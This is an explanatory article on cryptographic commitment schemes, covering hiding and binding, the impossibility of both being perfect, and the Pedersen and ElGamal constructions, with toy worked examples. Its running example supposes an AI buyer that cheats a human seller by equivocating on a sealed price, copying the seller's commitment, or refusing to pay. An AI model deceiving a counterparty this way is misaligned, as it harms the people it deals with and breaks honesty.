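# Perfectly Binding and Perfectly Hiding Commitments against a Computationally Unbounded Party

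## What is a cryptographic commitment, and what do hiding and binding mean?

A cryptographic commitment is a string of data, or an exchange of messages, that fixes a value so that one party, the sender, can reveal it later and another, the receiver, who holds the commitment, can check it. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) explains the idea with a padlocked box. The sender writes a value on paper, locks it in the box, gives the box to the receiver and keeps the key. Hiding means that the receiver cannot read the paper until the key arrives, and binding means that the sender cannot change what is written on it after handing over the box.

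The concept dates from the early 1980s, most notably from Manuel Blum's paper on flipping a coin by telephone. One caller commits to a random bit, the other announces a random bit, and the first then opens the commitment. The coin is heads if the bits match and tails if they differ. Neither caller can bias the result if the commitment is both hiding and binding. Sealed-bid auctions, electronic elections and zero-knowledge proofs (which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else) also rely on commitments.

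### Committing and revealing

Suppose a person is selling a machine and an AI agent is buying it for a company. Each has a reserve price, in whole thousands of euros from 0 to 10. The person will not sell below 4, and the AI will not pay more than 6. They agree that if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, the sale goes through at the midpoint, here 5, and otherwise there is no sale. This only works if neither side sees the other's price before fixing its own. If the person reveals the 4 first, the AI can claim that its own limit is also 4 and pay 4 instead of 5. Likewise, if the AI goes first, the person can claim a limit of 6 and receive 6. So each side seals its price in a commitment, and they open the commitments only after exchanging them.

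Schoenmakers (2026), in *Lecture Notes Cryptographic Protocols*, splits the procedure into a commit phase and a reveal phase. In the commit phase, the sender takes a value x, picks a random string r, computes C = commit(x, r) and sends C. In the reveal phase, the sender sends the pair (x, r), called the opening, and the receiver recomputes commit(x, r) and compares it with C. In some schemes, committing takes several messages in each direction, and the whole transcript serves as the commitment. Many schemes also need public parameters, such as group elements or random strings, which someone must choose beforehand and both parties use. Whoever chooses them may keep a trapdoor, which is secret knowledge about the parameters that lets its holder break a guarantee without any hard computation.

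Without the random string r, the commitment would not hide the price. There are only eleven possible prices, so the AI could compute the commitment for each one and see which matched the commitment it had received. A short r would barely help, because ten random bits would give only 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 possibilities, which a computer can check in an instant.

The AI and the person each send a commitment and receive the other's, so each has two ways to cheat. Each can try to read the other's price early, which attacks hiding, or try to open its own commitment at a more convenient price, which attacks binding.

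### The hiding game and the binding game

Cryptographers define hiding and binding each as a game with an exact winning condition. The definitions below follow Rotem (2023), *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*.

In the hiding game the attacker is the receiver. It sees the public parameters and names two values, say 4 and 7. An honest sender picks one by tossing a fair coin, commits to it and hands over the commitment. The attacker wins if it guesses which value is inside. Random guessing wins half the time, and a scheme is hiding if no attacker does noticeably better. The test is strict because the attacker chooses the values. Even if the AI has already worked out from market data that the person's price is either 4 or 7, the commitment must not help it decide between them. Crépeau writes in *Commitment* that the receiver should have no information beyond "what he already knew before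 the protocol".

The game covers only the content of the commitment, so the AI still learns that the person has sealed a price, and when. In some markets, even that is too much to disclose. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bid's existence, its timing and the bidder's identity can all reveal something about its size, and adds separate games for which auction a bid belongs to and who made it.

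In the binding game, the attacker is the sender. It sees the public parameters and wins if it produces one commitment C and two openings, (x, r) and (x′, r′), that both pass the receiver's check, with x ≠ x′. The attacker need not follow the commitment procedure when building C, and any two different values count, even a pair that would be useless in practice. For schemes with several rounds, *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) has the cheating sender go through the commit phase with an honest receiver and then try to produce acceptable openings to both 0 and 1. Opening one commitment to two different values is called equivocation. An AI that could equivocate would keep openings to both 4 and 6, wait for the person to reveal 4, and then "reveal" 4 as well.

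The hiding and binding games don't cover every attack. Schoenmakers notes that an outsider who controls the line could replace the sender's commitment and later replace the opening to match, so the parties need an authenticated channel. More subtly, the AI could send the person's commitment back as its own, wait for the opening and repeat that too, without learning the price in advance. Refusing identical strings prevents exact copying, but preventing the AI from turning the person's commitment into a related one requires non-malleability, a further property that neither game tests.

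### Perfect, statistical and computational guarantees

How much better than chance is "noticeably better", and how powerful an attacker must the scheme withstand? Three standard grades answer these questions.

| Guarantee | Attacker's computing power | Chance of winning the hiding game | Chance of winning the binding game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Unlimited | Exactly 1/2 | 0 |
| Statistical | Unlimited | At most 1/2 plus a negligible amount | Negligible |
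| Computational | Polynomial time | At most 1/2 plus a negligible amount | Negligible |

Every scheme has a security parameter k, which sets the length of its random strings and keys. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually stays below 1/k^c as k grows. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k^100 is not. An attacker runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k.

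An unbounded adversary is an idealised attacker with unlimited computing power, who can finish any computation, however long. No real machine or AI will ever have this power, but a guarantee that holds against the unbounded adversary also holds against every algorithm that anyone, human or AI, might discover later. Perfect and statistical guarantees are called unconditional because they do not depend on any problem being hard to solve. However, unlimited computing power does not let the attacker see the sender's coin tosses, and the guarantees do not cover an attacker who steals r from the sender's computer.

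For hiding, the three grades compare two probability distributions: the commitments the receiver might see if the sender sealed 4, and those it might see if the sender sealed 6. The statistical distance between distributions X and Y is

Δ(X; Y) = ½ · Σ |Pr[X = v] − Pr[Y = v]|, summed over all possible outcomes v.

The statistical distance Δ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. (Damgård and Nielsen leave out the factor ½, so their distances run up to 2.) An optimal attacker with unlimited computing power wins the hiding game with probability exactly ½ + Δ/2. Perfect hiding means Δ = 0 for every pair of values, and statistical hiding means Δ is negligible.

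A simple mask shows the difference between statistical and perfect hiding. Suppose the person adds a secret random whole number between 0 and n − 1 to the price and announces the sum. With a price of 4 the sum lies between 4 and n + 3, and with a price of 6 it lies between 6 and n + 5. The AI can tell the two prices apart only if the sum falls outside the overlap of these ranges. The distance Δ is 2/n, which is negligible if n = 2^k, so the mask hides statistically. Now suppose the person draws the secret number from 0 to 10 and announces only the remainder of the sum after division by 11. Every remainder is equally likely whatever the price, so Δ = 0 and the hiding is perfect, even with numbers this small. But the mask is worthless as a commitment because it isn't binding. A person who announced 9 can later claim that the price was 4 (with secret number 5) or 6 (with secret number 3).

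Xiao's *Round-optimal black-box statistically binding selective-opening secure commitments* measures binding by the highest success probability that any cheating sender can reach. Perfect binding means that this maximum is zero, because no commitment can be opened to two different values. Computational binding means only that nobody with realistic resources can find such a pair of openings, though enormous numbers of them may exist. No two-party scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, although that would be ideal.

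Damgård and Nielsen warn that computational security describes what happens as k grows, so a problem can be hard in that sense and still be easy at the sizes people actually use. One remedy is to state the limits as numbers. The lecture slides *Commitment Schemes* (2010) use the label (t, ε)-hiding, which ties the guarantee to a running time t and an advantage ε. This suits an unequal pair like the person and the AI rather well, since a stronger opponent has, among other things, a larger t or a better algorithm to run in the same time.

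### Groups, discrete logarithms and hash functions

Computational guarantees need a problem that is easy to generate but hard to solve. Many commitment schemes use a problem in a cyclic group of prime order. A group is a set in which multiplying or dividing any two elements gives an element of the set. It is cyclic if every element is a power of a single element g, called the generator. Its order n is the number of elements.

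A toy example is the set of powers of g = 2 modulo 23, where one keeps only the remainder after division by 23:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^x mod 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The next power, 2^11, is 1 again, so the order is 11, which is prime and happens to equal the number of possible prices. Exponents add modulo 11, so multiplying 6 = 2^9 by 9 = 2^5 gives 2^14 = 2^3 = 8. Because 11 is prime, we can also divide exponents by anything except 0, and every element except 1 is a generator. The Pedersen and ElGamal schemes use a second generator h alongside g. In the toy group, h = 3 = 2^8.

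The discrete logarithm of h is the exponent x for which g^x = h. The table shows that the discrete logarithm of 3 is 8. In practice, the group's order is a number of about 256 bits, which Schoenmakers gives as the usual recommendation, so the table would be too large to write down. Computing g^x from x is still fast, but the discrete logarithm assumption is that computing x from a random g^x is infeasible.

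Some schemes need a stronger assumption, called decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH). An attacker sees g^x and g^y for random x and y, plus a third element that is either g^(xy) or random. DDH assumes that no efficient attacker can tell which. In the toy group, x = 3 and y = 5 give g^x = 8, g^y = 9 and g^(xy) = 2^15 = 2^4 = 16. An attacker shown 8, 9 and 16 looks up the exponents 3, 5 and 4, notes that 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 4 modulo 11, and concludes that the third element is probably g^(xy). Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can therefore break DDH, but breaking DDH may not require computing them. Schoenmakers mentions elliptic-curve groups in which DDH is false although computing g^(xy) still seems hard, so DDH is the riskier assumption.

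It also shows how wide the gap between computational and statistical security can be. The statistical distance between genuine triples and triples with a random third element is 1 − 1/n, which is almost 1 for the sizes used in practice, so an unbounded adversary can tell them apart almost every time. If DDH holds, an efficient attacker does hardly better than guessing.

The other ingredient is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short one of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. It is collision-resistant if it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. Collisions always exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, so an unbounded adversary will find one. If the function behaved like a truly random one with k-bit outputs, an attacker who tried t inputs would find a collision with probability at most t²/2^k.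 With 256 bits, the attacker would need around 2^128 trials for a decent chance of success. Real hash functions are not random functions, and cleverer attacks sometimes exist. Researchers reported collisions for SHA-1, an older 160-bit function, in February 2017.

### Fixing a value and keeping a promise

Even when the scheme works, a commitment only stops a party from changing the value it sealed. It doesn't make the party do what it promised. Suppose the person opens first and reveals 4, and the AI has sealed 6, so under the rule it should buy at 5. The AI can no longer pretend that it sealed 4, but it can refuse to open and come back the next day with an offer of 4, or it can open the 6 and then not pay. Neither breaks binding, because the AI never opened one commitment to two values. The scheme also doesn't ensure that 6 was the AI's true limit.

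The same problem arises in auctions. Alpos and colleagues describe bidders who wait for rival bids to be revealed and then refuse to open their own if doing so would hurt them; in their protocol, such a bidder forfeits a deposit. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) considers how an auction should treat a bid that nobody opens. If the auction waits for it, anyone can stall the sale by committing and disappearing, and if it counts the bid as zero, a dishonest auctioneer can commit to many fake bids and reveal only the useful ones. The paper proposes a fine for every concealed bid. In the machine sale, as long as the person never sells below the floor, the AI can gain at most half the difference between the two prices by staying silent. That is at most 5,000 euros, so a larger deposit would remove the incentive. With a timed commitment,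 the receiver could also recover the value through a long computation if the AI stayed silent, though the AI would pay no penalty.

Writers on AI policy often use "commitment" to mean a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses "commitment devices" that enforce such promises, such as escrow payments and legal contracts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes a more technical approach, in which a contract sets constraints on an AI agent and a checker verifies proofs before running the agent's requested operations. This constrains the agent's actions directly, but it depends on a formal description that covers every relevant change, including changes from outside, and on restricting what the agent can reach by other routes.

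Promises of this kind can work with sealed values, but this takes some care. An escrow agent could hold the AI's money before the two sides exchange commitments, so that the AI cannot back out of paying. The AI would have to deposit the full 10,000 euros, because a deposit of 6,000 would reveal the sealed price.

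## Why can no commitment be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding?

No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because a perfectly hiding commitment is equally compatible with every possible value, while a perfectly binding one is compatible with only one.

### The proof for a single message

Suppose a one-message scheme is perfectly hiding, and the AI seals its limit of 6 by sending C = commit(6, r). C then has a positive probability of appearing when the sealed price is 6. Perfect hiding means C is equally likely when the price is 4, so some random string r′ must satisfy commit(4, r′) = C. Both (6, r) and (4, r′) therefore pass the person's check. With unlimited computing power, the AI can try every random string until it finds r′, wait for the person to reveal 4, and then open C as 4 too.

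Damgård and Nielsen argue from the receiver's side that a perfectly hiding commitment must have a second opening, r′. Without it, an unbounded receiver could run the same search, find nothing and conclude that the price was not 4, which the commitment must not reveal. But the sender can use the second opening, so the commitment is not perfectly binding.

If r is uniformly random, the probability of getting C from a given price is the number of random strings that turn that price into C, divided by the total number of random strings. Perfect hiding makes this probability the same for every price, so C has as many openings to 4 as to 6 or to any of the other nine prices. C therefore gives no evidence of which price the AI originally chose.

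A perfectly binding scheme has no hiding against an unbounded receiver, though it may hide very well from a limited one. If no commitment can be opened to two prices, a receiver who tries every combination of price and random string will find only the true price, and so learn it with certainty. Each guarantee can be achieved on its own. *Verified commitment schemes and reduction proofs in the lean proof assistant* (Blacquiere, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that the Pedersen scheme hides perfectly and the ElGamal scheme binds perfectly.

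The theorem is about which openings exist, not how long they take to find, so it leaves room for computational guarantees.

### Allowing a small chance of failure

The impossibility still holds if hiding and binding are each allowed to fail with a tiny probability, and the proof is only slightly longer. *Problem Set 4* (Canetti and Haitner, 2011) includes the perfect case as a 30-point problem and this one as a 30-point bonus.

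Let e be the statistical distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1, and let S be the set of strings that are possible commitments to 0 but not to 1. A commitment to 1 never falls in S. The probabilities of any set under two distributions differ by at most their statistical distance, so an honest commitment to 0 falls in S with probability at most e. If it falls outside S, it also has an opening to 1, which an unbounded sender can find. A sender who commits honestly to 0 can therefore open to 1 with probability at least 1 − e.

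Additive masks like those in the previous section illustrate the trade-off. The AI commits to a price of 6 by adding a secret random number and announcing the sum, and later wants to claim that the price was 4.

| Distance e between 4 and 6 | Secret number | Announcement | Unbounded receiver tells 4 from 6 | AI can open its 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | Remainder of the sum after division by 11 | 0.5 | 1 |
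| 0.01 | 0 to 199 | Sum | 0.505 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 3 | Sum | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, a price of 6 gives a sum between 6 and 205, and a price of 4 gives a sum between 4 and 203. After committing to 6, the AI can claim the price was 4 unless the sum is 204 or 205, which happens 2 times in 200. In the last row, a price of 6 gives a sum of 6, 7, 8 or 9, and the AI can claim the price was 4 if the sum is 6 or 7. The success rate is exactly 1 − e in all three rows, so no general proof could guarantee an honest committer a higher rate.

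If b is the best success rate of an unbounded sender, then e + b is at least 1. This bound does not depend on the security parameter k, so longer keys and random strings do not help. Statistical hiding makes e negligible, so b must be almost 1, but statistical binding requires b to be negligible.

Having more possible values makes little difference. If commitments to any two of the eleven prices are at most 0.01 apart, then for each price other than 6, the probability that an honest commitment to 6 has no opening to that price is at most 0.01. Over the ten other prices, these probabilities add up to at most 0.1. So with probability at least 0.9, the commitment has an opening to every price, and the AI could wait and then open it to whichever price suited it best.

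All this assumes that the AI seals its price honestly and only later looks for a second opening. A sender who plans to cheat from the start does better. With a secret number from 0 to 3, the AI can announce 6, which is both 6 + 0 and 4 + 2, so it is certain to have two openings. The same attack works on every one-message scheme without public parameters in which e is below 1, because some string must have two openings and an unbounded sender can find it before sending anything.

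### When committing takes several messages

In an interactive scheme, the receiver also tosses private coins, which the sender never sees. These coins can't help the receiver catch a sender who switches to another value, because they carry no information about the sender's value beyond what is already in the transcript.

Write r for the sender's private random string and s for the receiver's. A run produces the transcript t if two conditions hold. The value x and the string r must produce the sender's messages in t when the receiver's messages are as in t. Similarly, s must produce the receiver's messages in t when the sender's are as in t. The condition on the sender does not involve s, and the condition on the receiver does not involve x or r. Since the parties choose r and s independently, the probabilities multiply:

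Pr[t | x] = a_x(t) · b(t).

Here a_x(t) is the proportion of the sender's random strings that fit t when the value is x, and b(t) is the proportion of the receiver's strings that fit t. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) proves this factorisation for two-party protocols in general and deduces that the two parties' private random strings remain independent of each other once the transcript is known.

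The earlier proof now works with transcripts in place of strings. If the scheme hides perfectly, t is equally likely for 4 and for 6, so a_4(t) equals a_6(t), which is above zero because the AI produced t when it sealed 6. Some string r′ therefore fits t with the price 4. An AI that finds r′ is in the same position as an honest sender who sealed 4, because the person's string s, whatever it is, could have occurred in an honest run with 4 and r′. Honest openings always pass, so the AI's opening to 4 passes too, even if the reveal phase takes several messages and the person's check uses s. If the transcripts for 4 and 6 are at distance e, the switch works with probability at least 1 − e, as before.

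The argument also holds for a scheme that sometimes rejects honest senders. *Games and the Impossibility of Realizable Ideal Functionality*, by Datta, Derek and colleagues, states the perfect case of the impossibility result for protocols that are correct only "with high probability". Suppose honest openings fail with probability d. The AI then picks r′ at random from all the strings that fit, instead of taking the first one it finds. Because r′ and s are independent given t, the whole situation is within distance e of an honest run with the price 4, and the opening passes with probability at least 1 − e − d.

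The receiver follows the protocol throughout this attack, so statistical hiding against receivers who behave honestly during the commit phase is enough to rule out statistical binding. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* (2021) calls this weaker property honest-receiver hiding.

### Sharing the risk with a coin toss

The inequality e + b ≥ 1 seems to permit a compromise in which each party takes half the risk. Suppose a trusted outsider tosses a fair coin in public before the AI commits. On heads, the AI announces its price under the remainder mask, which gives perfect hiding but no binding. On tails, it announces the price openly, which gives perfect binding but no hiding. Then e = 0.5, an unbounded sender can equivocate half the time, and a receiver trying to tell 4 from 6 succeeds with probability 0.75.

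No ordinary scheme can limit both parties' cheating more than the coin-toss scheme does. In *Optimal bounds for quantum bit commitment*, Chailloux and Kerenidis (2011) score the sender's cheating by averaging the probabilities of successfully revealing 0 and of successfully revealing 1. An honest sender scores 1/2, and a sender who can always reveal either bit scores 1. The receiver's score is the probability of guessing the bit after the commit phase. In the proof, both parties follow the commit phase honestly and then check whether the transcript can be opened to both bits. Let p be the probability that it can. The sender scores at least 1/2 + p/2, because it can always reveal its own bit and can reveal the other with probability at least p. The receiver scores at least 1 − p/2, because it can guess at random when both bits are possible and knows the bit otherwise. The scores sum to at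 least 3/2, so at least one of them must be 3/4 or more, and the coin-toss scheme gives each party exactly 3/4.

But this compromise needs an outsider to toss the coin. If the receiver tosses it, it can always claim tails and read the price, and if the sender tosses it, it can always claim heads and keep its options open. In every scheme that two parties run alone, one of them can cheat in one of these ways. Call a finished transcript ambiguous if it has openings to both 0 and 1, and suppose for simplicity that the sender opens by revealing its bit and random string. The commit phase is then a finite game in which both players see every move. The sender tries to make the transcript ambiguous and the receiver tries to prevent it, each using only messages that an honest party might send. Because the game is finite and has no draws, one player has a strategy that wins however the other plays,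 and can find it by working backwards from the last message. If that player is the sender, it can always equivocate. If it is the receiver, its strategy also works against an honest sender, so it can read the sender's bit with certainty.

Without outside help, one of the two parties has no protection against an unbounded opponent. Coin flipping has a similar limit. Chailloux and Kerenidis note that in any classical (non-quantum) coin-flipping protocol, one player can force the outcome. *Quantum and classical coin-flipping protocols based on bit-commitment and their point games* (2015) proves that, in the family of classical protocols it studies, exactly one party can cheat successfully with probability 1.

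### How long a binding commitment must be

Perfect binding also sets a minimum commitment length. No commitment string can open to two values, so each value needs at least one string of its own. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so a perfectly binding commitment to one of M values needs at least log₂ M bits.

Hiding adds to this, because each value needs more possible commitments than the receiver can check. If each of the eleven prices has 2^128 possible commitments, perfect binding requires at least 11 × 2^128 different strings, which takes 132 bits.

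A 32-byte digest, such as the output of SHA-256, has 2^256 possible values. There are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte files, so on average 2^7,999,744 of them share each digest. At most 2^256 of these files can have a unique digest, a tiny fraction of the total. Even among 33-byte files, at most one in 256 can have a unique digest. Adding a random string to the input does not prevent files from sharing digests, because the number of possible digests stays the same.

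A 32-byte commitment to a large file can't be even statistically binding, because an unbounded sender can find a collision for any public parameters.

Designers accept this limit because short commitments are convenient. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* contrasts Manuel Blum's scheme, which needs a k-bit string for each committed bit, with a construction by Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest that needs only k bits for a message of any length. With k = 2,048, a commitment to a one-megabyte file would take about 2 gigabytes under Blum's scheme and 256 bytes under the other. By the counting argument, the 256-byte commitment can bind only computationally, and its security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

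### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that there are only two parties and that each sees exactly what the other sends. Damgård and Nielsen point out that noisy channels and groups of many players break these conditions, and that both guarantees can then hold unconditionally. Splitting the sender into two parties that must not communicate can also work, as in *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks*. The proof also assumes that the messages are classical. Quantum messages need a separate proof, but *Reexamination of Quantum Bit Commitment* reaches the same negative conclusion for them.

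The impossibility also depends on what outside help the two parties have. Public parameters that both can see don't make perfect hiding and perfect binding compatible, even if an honest outsider chose them. If e is the distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1, averaged over the choice of parameters, the sender can still cheat with probability at least 1 − e. *Commitment Schemes from OWFs with Applications to Quantum Oblivious Transfer* (2025) accordingly states the impossibility for schemes with a public setup key. An outsider can help more by giving each party different secret information, but *Constructions and Bounds for Unconditionally Secure Commitment Schemes* (Blundo, Masucci and colleagues, 2000) shows that even then the sender keeps a small chance of cheating.

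Finally, the receiver must usually accept honest openings. Without that requirement, a scheme could be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding if the sender committed by sending a blank message and the receiver rejected every opening.

Despite its title, *Perfect Hiding and Perfect Binding Universally Composable Commitment* presents schemes that come in either a perfectly hiding version or a perfectly binding one. The theorem also applies to using one scheme of each kind together, because the two commitments work as a single commitment to the price. If the AI commits to the same price under both schemes, an unbounded receiver can recover it from the perfectly binding commitment. If the AI instead splits the price into two random parts that add up to it modulo 11, and commits to one part under each scheme, the receiver learns nothing about the price, but an unbounded AI can change the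 total by changing the part in the perfectly hiding commitment.

The machine sale is different because its two commitments contain different parties' prices. The theorem applies to each commitment separately, so the person's can hide unconditionally while the AI's binds unconditionally.

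## How do Pedersen and ElGamal commitments divide the two guarantees?

The Pedersen scheme hides perfectly, but it binds only as long as the sender cannot compute a certain discrete logarithm. The ElGamal scheme binds perfectly, but it hides only under the stronger DDH assumption. Both use two generators, g and h, of a group of prime order n, and an ElGamal commitment is a Pedersen commitment with one more group element attached.

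### The Pedersen scheme

The scheme dates from the CRYPTO conference of 1991. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, took it from a draft paper on voting by Bos, Chaum and Purdy and changed only the way of choosing g and h. To commit to a value m between 0 and n − 1, the sender picks a random r from the same range and sends

C = g^m · h^r.

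The opening is the pair (m, r). Committing takes fewer than two multiplications per bit of the value.

Suppose the AI's limit in a second machine sale is 7, and it picks r = 4. In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3, it computes 2^7 = 13 and 3^4 = 12. Their product is 156, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so the AI sends C = 18.

The Pedersen commitment C = g^m h^r is perfectly hiding. Since h is a generator, h^r takes each of the n group elements exactly once as r runs from 0 to n − 1, so a uniformly random r makes h^r uniformly random. Multiplying by the fixed element g^m only rearranges the group, so C is uniformly distributed whatever m is. The statistical distance between commitments to any two values is therefore 0.

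The commitment 18 has exactly one opening to each of the eleven prices:

| Price m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number r | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Even a receiver who can compute discrete logarithms learns nothing about m from the commitment. Let h = g^x, where x = 8 in the toy group. The receiver finds that 18 = 2^6, so m + 8r leaves remainder 6 when divided by 11. This equation has two unknowns, and every column of the table is a solution.

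The same table shows how an unbounded sender can cheat. If the person's floor turns out to be 2, an honest opening sets the price at the midpoint, 4.5. But the AI can instead open its commitment with m = 2 and r = 6 and buy at 2.

To do this, the AI has to find the 6, and that turns out to be as hard as finding x. Suppose someone has two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), of the same commitment, with m ≠ m′. Comparing exponents gives m + xr = m′ + xr′ modulo n, and therefore

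x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r) modulo n.

The division is always possible, because if r and r′ were equal, m and m′ would have to be equal too. In the example, x = (7 − 2)/(6 − 4) = 5/2, which is 8 modulo 11 because 2 × 8 = 16 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11.

Anyone who finds two openings can compute the discrete logarithm of h with two subtractions and one division, so nobody can equivocate unless they can compute that logarithm. Damgård and Nielsen note that a proof of this kind is more meaningful at the key sizes used in practice when the conversion adds less work. Converting two openings into the logarithm adds almost none.

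The connection also runs the other way. A sender who knows x can open C to any value m′ by revealing

r′ = r + (m − m′)/x modulo n.

If the AI knows that x = 8 and wants to change its committed price from 7 to 4, it computes 3/8 = 10 (mod 11) and reveals r′ = 4 + 10 ≡ 3 (mod 11), which matches the table's entry under price 4. A sender who knows x doesn't even need to choose a price before committing. *Commitments & identification* (Kraavi, 2024), which uses the same toy group, describes a cheating sender who picks a random s and sends g^s. Once the sender knows which m would be convenient, it reveals m and r = (s − m)/x. The receiver can't distinguish g^s from an honest commitment, because both are uniformly random group elements.

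### The ElGamal scheme

An ElGamal commitment adds g^r to the Pedersen commitment:

(g^r, g^m · h^r).

With m = 7 and r = 4, the first part is 2^4 = 16 and the second is 18, as before, so the sender sends (16, 18). The receiver checks both parts when the sender reveals m and r.

The first part makes the scheme perfectly binding. Different values of r between 0 and n − 1 give different values of g^r, so g^r fixes r. That fixes h^r, and dividing the second part by h^r leaves g^m, which fixes m. The proof does not assume that anything is hard to compute. The AI's false opening, m = 2 and r = 6, still passes the check on the second part, but it fails the check on the first part because 2^6 = 18 and the AI has already sent 16.

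The extra element also gives an unbounded receiver the second equation that the Pedersen scheme withholds. In the example, the receiver:

1. finds the discrete logarithm of 16, which is r = 4;
2. computes h^r = 3^4 = 12;
3. divides 18 by 12, which gives 13, because 12 × 13 = 156 leaves remainder 18;
4. finds the discrete logarithm of 13, which is m = 7.

The schemes differ in how many openings each commitment has. In the toy group there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible openings, each a pair of price and random number. The Pedersen scheme maps them onto 11 commitments, so 11 openings share each commitment, while the ElGamal scheme maps each opening to its own commitment. The ElGamal scheme achieves this perfect binding with a commitment twice as long.

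The name comes from ElGamal encryption, which has the same form, with h as the public key and x as the private key. Yannick Seurin's online chapter *Commitment Schemes* describes a variant in which the value is itself a group element M and the commitment is (g^r, M · h^r). Anyone who knows x can then recover M directly by decrypting the commitment.

### Why hiding needs a stronger assumption

For the Pedersen scheme, it is enough that the discrete logarithm of h is hard to find. The ElGamal scheme needs DDH.

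Suppose an attacker on DDH receives h = g^x, g^r and a third element Z, which is either g^(xr) or random. It picks m at random from the two values in the hiding game and builds the pair (g^r, g^m · Z). If Z is g^(xr), it equals h^r, so the pair is an honest commitment to m. If Z is random, the second part of the pair is uniformly random and independent of m. Anyone who wins the hiding game with probability 1/2 + a on honest commitments therefore wins with probability exactly 1/2 on the random pairs. The DDH attacker can tell the two cases apart with advantage a by checking whether the guess is right. If DDH holds, a must be negligible.

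Conversely, a receiver who can break DDH can test prices one at a time. To test 7 against the commitment (16, 18), it divides 18 by 2^7 = 13 to get 12, then checks whether 3, 16 and 12 have the form g^x, g^r and g^(xr). They do. To test 4, it divides 18 by 2^4 = 16 to get 4, and finds that 3, 16 and 4 do not have this form. There are eleven possible prices, so the receiver needs at most eleven tests, and it never computes a discrete logarithm.

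DDH also fails in the group of all non-zero remainders modulo a large prime, and Schoenmakers sets an exercise on breaking ElGamal encryption there. In the toy version, the group is the remainders from 1 to 22 modulo 23, and each can be written as 5^x. Raising 5^x to the power 11 gives 1 if x is even and 22 if x is odd. The receiver applies this test to g^r, to h and to the second part of the commitment, and works out whether m is odd or even. It therefore wins the hiding game with prices 4 and 7 every time. The test is quick even for primes with thousands of digits, because raising a number to a power is fast. This is one reason to use a group of prime order, where an element's exponent is not inherently odd or even.

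### Calculating with sealed values

In both schemes, multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. Pedersen needed this for verifiable secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret among several people and each can check that the dealer has not cheated.

Suppose a dealer wants any two shareholders to be able to recover the secret 7, while one alone learns nothing. The dealer picks a random line through the secret, say s(i) = 7 + 2i, and a second random line, t(i) = 4 + 5i. Working modulo 23, the dealer publishes 18, a commitment to 7 with random number 4, and 6, a commitment to 2 with random number 5. Shareholder 1 privately receives s(1) = 9 and t(1) = 9, and checks that 2^9 · 3^9 and 18 × 6 both equal 16. Two shareholders together have two points on the first line, so they can recover s(0) = 7.

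Pedersen calls this scheme and one that Feldman published in 1987 "dual". Feldman's shareholders can be certain that their shares are consistent even if the dealer has unlimited computing power, but the secret is safe only while a computational problem stays hard. Pedersen's scheme protects the secret unconditionally, but a dealer who finds x can hand out inconsistent shares. Pedersen proves that secret sharing in which only the dealer sends messages cannot provide both guarantees against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and adds that a weaker attacker would also succeed. Because shares can be checked quickly, the attacker only needs to be able to quickly solve any problem whose answer is quick to check.

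For a sealed-price sale, the same arithmetic is a weakness. Suppose the person seals a floor of 7 as the Pedersen commitment 18, and the AI, whose limit is 10, must now commit under the same g and h. The AI multiplies 18 by h = 3 and sends the result, 8. This commits it to the same price, which it doesn't yet know, with the random number increased by 1. The two commitments differ, so a rule against identical strings does not prevent the copying. When the person reveals (7, 4), the AI reveals (7, 5), and the sale goes through at 7 instead of 8.5.

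The attack also works on ElGamal commitments. The AI turns (16, 18) into (16 × 2, 18 × 3), which is (9, 8) modulo 23. Both schemes are malleable, and making hiding or binding unconditional does not prevent this.

### One logarithm breaks every commitment

The exponent x depends only on g and h, so everyone who uses the same parameters relies on the same secret. Anyone who computes x can attack all their commitments with almost no further computation.

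Once x is known, each false opening in the Pedersen scheme takes one subtraction, one division and one addition. In the ElGamal scheme, a receiver who knows x no longer has to find a separate r for each commitment, because raising the first part to the power x gives (g^r)^x = h^r. For the commitment (16, 18), this gives 16^8 = 12, and dividing 18 by 12 gives g^m = 13, as before.

The final step is to recover m from g^m. With only eleven possible prices, a short table is enough. Schoenmakers notes that if m could be any value in the full range and the receiver has no other information about it, finding m from g^m is still a hard discrete logarithm problem. This protects m from someone who has only stolen x, but not from someone who can compute any discrete logarithm.

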